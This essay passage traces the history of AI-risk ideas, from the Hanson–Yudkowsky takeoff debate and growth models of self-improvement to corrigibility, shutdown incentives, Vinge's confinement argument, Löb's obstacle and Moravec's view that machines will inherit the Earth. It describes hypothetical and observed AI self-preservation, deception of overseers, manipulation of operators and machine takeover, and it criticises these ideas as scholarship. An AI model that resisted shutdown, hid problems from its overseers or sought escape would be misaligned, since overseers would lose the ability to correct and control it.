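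These priorities make sense if the scenario is right. If the takeoff is slow, however, people can watch an AI misbehave and correct it, and a design that would be unsafe at unlimited power may be fine for several years. Much of the case for working on goals first, and on little else, therefore depended on how fast the takeoff would be, which nobody had yet tried to calculate.

### Hanson's objection

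Hanson, the economist from the extropians' mailing list, doubted that one program could pull so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued the point on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published both sides as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The debate starts from an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

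Hanson drew on the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and went on to lead a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart had been remarkably right about the technology, but his tools do not seem to have made his own team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

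Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He gave most weight to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He explained in a 2013 paper that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for centuries, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could.

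Hanson was not convinced that an AI had a greater cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools. He had listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated every other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, including the possibility that one AI takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against its rivals.

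By then, both agreed that tools could improve tools, and on which factors would let one project pull far ahead of the others. They disagreed about how large those factors were, and in 2008 history was the only evidence they had for estimating them.

### Putting numbers on the loop

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to identify what one would have to measure, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Engineers describe a chain reaction by *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction cannot sustain itself if *k* is below one, and it grows exponentially if *k* is above one. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, so he could easily shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended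 on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are released late. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky used the analogy to distinguish the positions people held, and said he did not intend it as an argument. If the equivalent of *k* for AI is well below one, each further gain needs exponentially more computing, and millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than a single von Neumann would. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If it is well above one, and the AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories, the result is the intelligence explosion Good described.

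Yudkowsky favoured the view that an intelligence explosion would happen, partly because of evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not seem to be getting exponentially harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also relies on evidence about natural selection, which may not be a good guide to how hard engineers will find the next improvement.

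Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, put the question as a formula:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. While people do the design work, optimisation power depends on their number and skill. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence. The formula does not determine whether an explosion will happen, but it does show that Good's missing premise is about recalcitrance.

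This can be calculated with a simple growth model in which AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of software quality. Doubling quality then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the software is also twice as good after each doubling, so the same chips do research twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before.

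If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | About 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | About 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 3 years and 4 months |

At *r* = 1, recalcitrance stays constant and quality grows exponentially. When *r* is below 1, recalcitrance rises as the software improves, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. When *r* is above 1, recalcitrance falls and each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months.

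The result is very sensitive to *r* near one. Going from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from a generation to the length of a doctorate. Even at 1.2, the second doubling still takes almost 11 months, which is far slower than the fastest scenario, nicknamed "AI-go-FOOM" in Yudkowsky's paper. In Yudkowsky's own version from 1996, computing speed doubled after two years, then one year, then six months, and so reached infinity after four years. No finite value of *r* gives that series, because it requires every doubling to take the same amount of research.

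### What stops the doublings

Infinite quality is impossible, so the assumptions behind the 41 months must fail at some point. A fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of computation, and for any given job there must be a best possible program to run on them. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall towards zero. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the limits on computation that restrict this sort of improvement. Any explosion must end because of these limits, but they don't determine whether it ends after two doublings or twenty.

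Experiments are a more immediate constraint. To find out whether an idea works, an AI company usually has to train a model, and if the hardware is fixed, more researchers, however clever, must share the same chips. Training also takes time, often weeks or months for a large model. Changes to the instructions around a model can take effect the same day, but changes to how it learns have to wait for the next training run. Like Fermi's late neutrons, these delays may keep the loop slow enough for people to follow.

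Even a small share of work left to people greatly limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does nine tenths of the research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, the whole goes only ten times as fast. If people do one hundredth, it goes at most a hundred times as fast. This is a reason to be careful with reports that AI has automated "most" of something.

### Evidence from AI research on AI

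Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reviewed such comparisons in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and judged that *r* could well be above one. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the process with values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2, and let *r* fall as the software neared its limits. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten.

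Their range includes every row of the table above, so estimates of this kind do not yet settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The history is also hard to interpret because companies were buying many more chips while they hired more researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two effects in 2025, using data on four leading laboratories. In one version of their model, researchers could readily substitute for computing power, but when the model accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, adding more of either helped little without more of the other. If the second result is right, thinking faster on fixed hardware achieves little.

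Even clear evidence that AI speeds up research would not settle whether an intelligence explosion will occur, because an explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing as the AI improves. If AI makes research twice as fast and the factor stays at two, the rate of progress doubles once and then remains constant.

Sceptics have used falling returns as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found no case of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and observed that people had devised every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. El Louadi also reported that annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly improvement on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

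The comparison is weaker than it looks, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and the best models were already close to that. El Louadi also expects each improvement to take less effort than the last if an explosion is coming, but the growth model does not require this. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling of quality takes 41 per cent more effort than the last, and progress still accelerates because AI supplies the effort. The observation about who had the ideas is a better argument, because the growth model assumes that AI does all the research.

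Klainerman concedes that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems, and some of the edits make it better at editing. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he thinks neither comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to the origin of life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what gradient a system could follow to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

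His question about new concepts points to a weakness in the estimates of *r*. They come from a period when people supplied the conceptual breakthroughs, so if AI can't supply these, the returns to its research will be lower than the historical figures suggest. The comparison with living cells is a weaker objection to Good's argument, because a loop that still needs people in a few places can be very fast, even though their share of the work limits its speed.

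Society may also determine how fast AI advances. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many scenarios of AI catastrophe underestimate how far people can resist or redirect a technology, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could change its course before it arrives. His argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most businesses, which cannot reorganise themselves every few months. But unless a government steps in, an AI company that uses its own models can change how it works without anyone else's permission, so institutions probably slow the self-improvement loop much less than they slow the use of its results.

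### One team, one program

On this evidence, the feedback loop was a productive framing. Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue from historical examples such as farming and Engelbart's work, whereas researchers can now use data to estimate the returns and debate whether they are above or below one. Good also described the machines rather well. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network that learns by positive and negative reinforcement and handles ordinary language fluently. Until then, he thought, people and machines working closely together would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats.

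The picture of one small team with one program misled people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Klainerman writes that the effort reportedly involved up to 10,000 agents working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Jedlička writes that only a handful of large corporations, backed by banks, investors and government agencies, do leading AI research. The plan Yudkowsky abandoned in 2000, in which companies would buy programming tools to save money and an industry would grow around them, was closer to what happened. Hanson was right that progress would need a large community, but his expectation of widely shared gains looks only partly right because so few companies now lead the field.

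The mistake gave SIAI, a very small organisation, a reason to think that a couple of dozen people might build the decisive program, and to treat the program's goals as nearly the whole of the safety problem. It is harder to say what research this displaced. MIRI published Hanson's objections at book length, so the people around it knew the alternative, and in the early 2000s there were no AI companies like today's to study.

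The single-team picture also left out how everybody else would react. Jedlička finds the same fault in a 2025 model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would not interfere and that "citadels of technophobia" would be "worrying about something else". Klainerman reports that by autumn 2026 politicians were discussing aggressive federal oversight of AI, and the head of Anthropic had called for slower development of the most advanced models.

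## Switching off, confining and predicting a smarter machine

Good and Vinge gave reasons to expect that people would fail to switch off, confine or predict a machine more capable than its makers. Early AI safety researchers later worked on the same problems, though they did not always get them from Good or Vinge.

### Cutting the power

In his 1970 paper, Good considered the suggestion that people should stand ready to cut the power to an ultraintelligent machine. In his answer, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, the machine keeps its power by influencing the people who control the switch. It could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and favour older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could get people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary to imprison or execute them. Good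 concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

Good did not explain why a machine would act to stay on, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. He had presented it on 4 November 2007 at a Foresight Institute weekend, where he asked participants to design the year 2030 assuming that self-improving AI and molecular nanotechnology both existed. The talk drew openly on the books. Omohundro used Drexler's *Nanosystems* to estimate future computing power, showed a slide from Kurzweil and quoted Good's 1965 paper. Like Bostrom, he ended the quotation just before the condition that the machine be docile. Nothing suggests that he knew Good's 1970 passage about the power supply, which writers on AI risk seem to have overlooked until about 2012.

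Omohundro asked his audience to imagine a machine whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It can't win games if someone turns it off, so it will try to stay on, even though nobody designed it to value its own survival. More resources would let it win more games, so it will try to acquire them. It will also try to keep its goal from being changed, because it would win fewer games if it had a different goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

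The argument treats the machine as a rational agent of the kind economists describe. Such an agent assigns a number, called its utility, to every possible future. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro relied on a theorem that John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and later theorists developed. Under this theorem, an agent that does not act this way can lose resources and gain nothing. His example was a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so burns petrol driving in circles. He admitted that the theory describes people poorly and that many AI programs had no explicit utility function, but he expected self-improving machines to notice such waste and adopt a utility function.

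Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012, calling it "instrumental convergence". He argued that some things are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals would probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates.

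An instruction to stop does not obviously solve the problem. Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's example of a machine that must make a million paperclips and then shut down safely. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so a strict maximiser would keep counting, and might turn the planet into counting equipment to make a mistake slightly less likely.

### What shutdown should be worth

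By 2015 researchers at MIRI and FHI were trying to design an agent with no motive to resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and would make sure that people could also correct any new systems it built.

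"Corrigibility" examines a simplified case in which an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Since the agent maximises utility, its designers have to decide how much utility it should get from being shut down.

Suppose completing the task is worth 100 and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can put effort into hiding a problem from them, which lowers that chance to 10 per cent, or into alarming them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Doing either reduces the value of the completed task to 90. The table gives the agent's expected utility.

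| Value of shutdown | Do neither | Hide the problem | Alarm the programmers | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 82 | 18 | Hide the problem |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 | Do neither |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 | Alarm the programmers |

In the top row, hiding the problem gives a 90 per cent chance of 90 and a 10 per cent chance of 10, which averages 82. An agent that values shutdown too little will give something up to prevent it, and one that values it too much will give something up to bring it about. Soares and colleagues pointed out that the second kind of agent might deliberately cause harm so that people would press the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that this is ordinary expected-value reasoning. In its example, a gambler with even odds of winning $100 or $10 should accept a top prize of only $90 if the chance of winning it increases to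 three in four, because the average win rises from $55 to $70.

The middle row suggests making shutdown worth exactly as much as carrying on. But the value of carrying on changes as the agent acts and learns, so a fixed value for shutdown won't keep matching it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI, one of the paper's authors, had proposed utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown. In the version the paper analyses, the agent receives enough compensation for shutdown to match what it would expect if nobody pressed the button. It then has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press.

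Unfortunately, the agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it writes the software for construction machines. Making them stop safely when someone presses the button takes a little effort, and the agent won't make that effort because the compensation covers any loss from a bad shutdown.

A stranger fault is that the agent can gain, by its own calculation, from arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10, and the compensation for shutdown rises to 10 as well. The agent now calculates that it will get 10 however the coin lands, twice what it expected from watching.

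Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements, and suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation entirely. They also rejected the simpler idea of adding penalties for deception, since the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions that the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread.

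Other researchers proposed making the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a shutdown command as evidence that it may be doing something wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in specifying the possible goals can remove its incentive to obey. Soares and colleagues gave an example of such an error, in which an AI is certain it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the AI the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escapes control will shut itself down. That proposal has to deal with the bottom row of the table.

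### Objections to the maximiser

All these calculations assume an agent that maximises a utility function. Burden and colleagues note that people often act from anger or sadness and do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence does not require maximising. They add that the assumption fits much of machine learning "in some sense", because training usually raises a reward or lowers an error score. But a system trained this way need not maximise anything once training ends.

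An agent also won't necessarily do what would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often conclude that it will without enough justification. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. *The Veto Variable*, which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

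The philosopher David Thorstad adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to stop is itself information, because it suggests that somebody has noticed a danger. An agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that would have earned the highest score in training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those goals would lead a model to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that trained models learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the assumption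 of equal likelihood, but it does less to remove the underlying worry, because a model could also generalise a habit of finishing its task whatever the consequences.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), along with work from 2025, show that current models usually accept shutdown but sometimes evade or resist it, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the situation.

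Thorstad cautions that resistance during a harmless task is weak evidence of what a model would do if its actions threatened a catastrophe. The cause of the resistance is also uncertain. Omohundro's chess machine resists because it calculates that it would win fewer games if it were switched off, whereas a language model may be playing a character with a survival instinct, as characters in stories often have. Zhang and colleagues note that such a model could still do real harm once it can act through tools.

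Even so, the question about switching a machine off has carried over to trained models better than the questions about confinement and prediction. Both of the 2026 papers cite Omohundro and Soares et al. for the underlying theory, and neither depends on the models maximising utility. By the standard used here, the framing was productive, although much of its original mathematics describes a kind of agent that nobody has built.

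Some of that mathematics has led to training methods. Elliott Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length, and so don't prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often and to play both well. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because the agent passes up the longer game about half the time even if it offers a thousand more coins. He calls the loss a "safety tax", and thinks people should have better evidence that agents would resist shutdown before accepting it.

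### Locking the machine in

Drexler also expected superhuman machines, but thought people could confine them physically or build rules into them, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge answered him in the 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

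At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner could spend a decade planning one reply while the masters wait just over five minutes.

But the difference in speed also works against the prisoner. In those five minutes the masters might type only a few hundred words, so the prisoner gets very little new information for all the time it has to think. It also has to wait to see how they react to a suggestion. Vinge therefore assumed that thought can largely make up for missing information. His argument also requires conditions that might all hold but don't follow from speed: the prisoner must want to leave, and its masters must act on advice they cannot check, without help from other fast machines.

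Vinge distinguished speed from insight. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably he thought a confined mind with better ideas, as well as more time, would be even harder to hold.

He also argued against built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Thorstad's safety tax is a version of this problem.

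SIAI largely gave up on containing AI and focused on its goals instead. Yudkowsky had already written in 2001 that safeguards that depend on an AI's limitations would eventually fail. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) rejected the idea of an "extra conscience module" that restrains an AI against its own preferences. They wanted an AI that prefers to be friendly and would keep that preference, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The research programmes they hoped to start covered AI designs with stable goals, brain emulation, models of AI risk and better institutions, but not confinement. Soares and colleagues took the same view five years later, and thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

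The 2010 paper cites Vinge's essay only for the word "Singularity". SIAI's researchers clearly knew the essay, and its argument about confinement probably helped persuade them. But Yudkowsky could have reached the same conclusion from his own expectation of a very fast takeoff.

This framing seems to have partly distorted thinking about confinement. Vinge's argument was about one immensely fast mind in a sealed room, and if confinement cannot hold such a mind, there seems little point in studying how to confine it well. Today's models write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster. People can also restrict the models' access, keep logs and use other models to check their work. These measures can catch many failures even if they would not hold a superintelligence. It is harder to say how much useful work the argument prevented, since nobody in 2010 had a system like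 today's to practise on.

Competition has turned out to matter more than an AI's ability to talk its way out of confinement. Zhang and colleagues write that organisations increasingly let AI agents use tools that change real systems, for instance to schedule work, update customer records and edit files. Users gave the agents this access in order to get work done, without the agents having to persuade them.

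### Trusting a successor

Vinge wrote in 1993 that novelists had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not predict what smarter minds would do. MIRI noticed that a machine that redesigns itself would face a similar problem, and called it Vingean reflection.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to decide on more general grounds whether to trust the successor.

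People already do this with chess programs. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that they could still see how it searched through possible games and conclude that it was trying to win. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for similar but stronger guarantees about what an AI is trying to do. They thought a self-improving AI might have to make a million changes in a row to its code without a catastrophic one. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent, which helps to explain why they wanted something close to proof.

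The standard expected-utility calculation is little help, because the agent would have to work out what its successor would do in each situation. A proof can cover all the successor's actions without listing them. The agent might follow a rule such as "do nothing unless you can prove that it is safe" and build a successor that follows the same rule.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to approving even this successor. Suppose both agents use the same formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. The first agent knows that its successor will act only after proving the action safe. To approve the successor, it needs to establish that whatever the successor proves is true, which means showing, for any statement the system can express, that if the system proves the statement, the statement is true.

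Löb showed that a formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If it could do so for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. For example, because "0 = 1" is false, a system that proves "if '0 = 1' is provable, it is true" has in effect proved that it never proves "0 = 1", and so never contradicts itself. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

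*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* reports that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded that an agent can trust only a successor whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. This is a serious problem for a theory of self-improving machines, since the logic would have to get weaker with every generation. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, the strongest attempted fixes lead to contradictions, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination, in which each agent leaves a task to its successor, trusting it to do the work.

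*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes how much the theorem matters. It argues that no agent should expect to establish from inside its own logic that its conclusions are true, because that depends on how its symbols relate to the world. People use reasoning that could be formalized every day without first proving it sound. This seems a fair objection to demanding complete self-trust in advance, though it leaves open what weaker evidence would be enough to approve a successor.

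MIRI called proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. It did not expect real agents to act entirely on formal proofs, but it hoped that the insights would transfer. So far few have transferred to trained models, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which occupied capable researchers for years, has had little bearing on the machines that people built. AI companies decide whether to release a new model by testing it, and nobody can yet state in logical terms what it would mean for a large neural network to be safe, let alone prove that one is. The general problem of trusting a system whose actions people cannot foresee is as real as Vinge thought, and it becomes more pressing as AI does more of the work of building AI.

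Proof may still be useful for a narrower purpose. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. Such a proof could guarantee stated properties of the code, which is a much smaller task than showing that a successor's goals are good.

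## Machines as humanity's heirs, and the question of what they would value

Research on keeping a machine's goals stable, or its off switch working, assumes that people ought to stay in charge. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to lose control and did not much mind. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his 1998 book *Robot*, he calls intelligent machines a near-term inevitability and says they could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He regards them as our children and writes that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

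Moravec predicts that machines will outcompete people, and he judges this acceptable. Someone can accept either the prediction or the judgment without the other. Most founders of early AI safety came to accept something like the prediction and reject the judgment, although Yudkowsky at first accepted a version of both.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec based the prediction on a theory of evolution. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people depend on their genes and also on a growing body of culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to look after it, but he wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, because culture will then no longer need people.

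He thought customers would bring this about voluntarily. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him in *Wired*, reports his forecast that people would buy a robot to clean the house, then upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that seems to understand them. He expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people.

Moravec's evaluation relied partly on a separate argument about survival, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes from *Mind Children*. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger and more capable culture copes better with such dangers, and the largest disasters are the rarest, so he concluded that "by growing rapidly enough, a culture has a finite chance of surviving forever".

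To calculate how fast is fast enough, suppose a culture has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in its first century, and that growth changes the risk in later centuries.

| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | About 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | About 93% | 0 |
| Halves every century | About 98% | About 98% |

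In the second row the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the risks add up to infinity, and the culture eventually dies. A culture can survive forever only if the total is finite. Moravec's reasoning is therefore correct if growth reduces risk quickly enough, but in the quoted passage he doesn't estimate how quickly it does.

The more serious problem is that the argument is about the survival of a culture, which might continue without any people. For anyone who wants people to survive, the machines are also a danger, and could easily be the largest one. Machines also don't have to replace people for civilisation to grow, since a human civilisation whose machines stayed obedient would be larger and better at deflecting asteroids too.

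Moravec did propose ways to keep machines obedient. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes fully automated companies with all of corporate law built into their motives, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, so that they would have no desire to cheat. They might still interpret the laws creatively, so people would need to spend some time tuning them to follow the intended spirit. Other clauses would make law-abiding companies band together against a rogue. Robots would not get the vote, and human voters would tax the companies to pay everyone a pension from birth.

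When Platt objected that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that crafting the machines and the laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". That task is close to the purpose Yudkowsky gave the Singularity Institute a few years later.

Moravec, by contrast, expected the arrangement to be temporary. In his example, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The machines there evolve freely, outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He saw the robots as a continuation of humanity rather than its demise, and thought they might even recreate people in simulation out of interest in their origins.

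Moravec also gave a reason to expect the free machines to be decent. In a community of immortals with long memories, those with a reputation for honesty will find partners more easily than cheats will. This argument is reasonable for beings who have something to offer each other, but people would have little to offer. In the same essay, Moravec wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten. He thought this might routinely happen to people who stayed on Earth too long before converting themselves into machines.

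### The same prediction with other verdicts

Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". But Minsky agreed with Moravec. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answers yes, "but they will be our children".

Minsky reached the same answer by starting from the limits of the human body and brain. Medicine had raised the average lifespan, but the maximum had stayed near 115 years. Experiments on memory suggested that people retain at most about two bits a second. At twelve hours a day for a century, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994. Minsky expected people to replace their worn-out parts one after another, including the brain, until they had turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw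 little sense in dividing humans and machines into "us" and "them".

This is easier to accept than Moravec's version, because the people who change are the ones who benefit. It offers nothing to those who don't want to change, and Minsky found many of them. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, which he found "rather worrisome". He asked what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes, but he left these questions to a future ethics.

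Good had considered another possibility in his 1970 paper, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes. If machines replaced people and could not be conscious, their society would still be complex and interesting, but nobody would be there to experience it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, but still preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he thought their value was negative. Few readers will share that preference, but Good had noticed that the value of a machine society depends on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody knew how to establish.

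Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains by evolving neural networks, accepted the prediction and was terrified of it. He published *The Artilect War* in 2005. An artilect, or artificial intellect, is a machine with abilities trillions of trillions of times above ours. In a later paper summarising the book, de Garis divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, "Terrans", who would stop them by force, and "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects themselves. He expected the first two groups to fight a war that would kill billions before the end of this century.

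The death toll comes from extending a graph through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very weak evidence. His polls are more interesting. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out, and the votes usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who chose to attend a talk on godlike machines are not a representative sample, but about half of them were willing to take the risk, so Moravec was not alone in his evaluation.

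In an earlier draft of the book, de Garis (2001) also responded to the hope that machines would respect us as their parents. He wrote that they might, but that nobody could be certain. People swat mosquitoes without thinking about how intricate they are, and a sufficiently superior machine might regard us the same way.

De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects rather than design them, which would make their behaviour too complex to predict. In his account, the Cosmists would build artilects despite this danger, and the Terrans would kill to prevent it. Neither side tries to build a machine that reliably values people, which is what early AI safety researchers set out to do.

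### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Extropian readers knew these positions well. The Extropy Institute printed Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994) in the proceedings of its first conference. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) compared de Garis with Moravec for the mailing list and did not need to explain who Moravec was.

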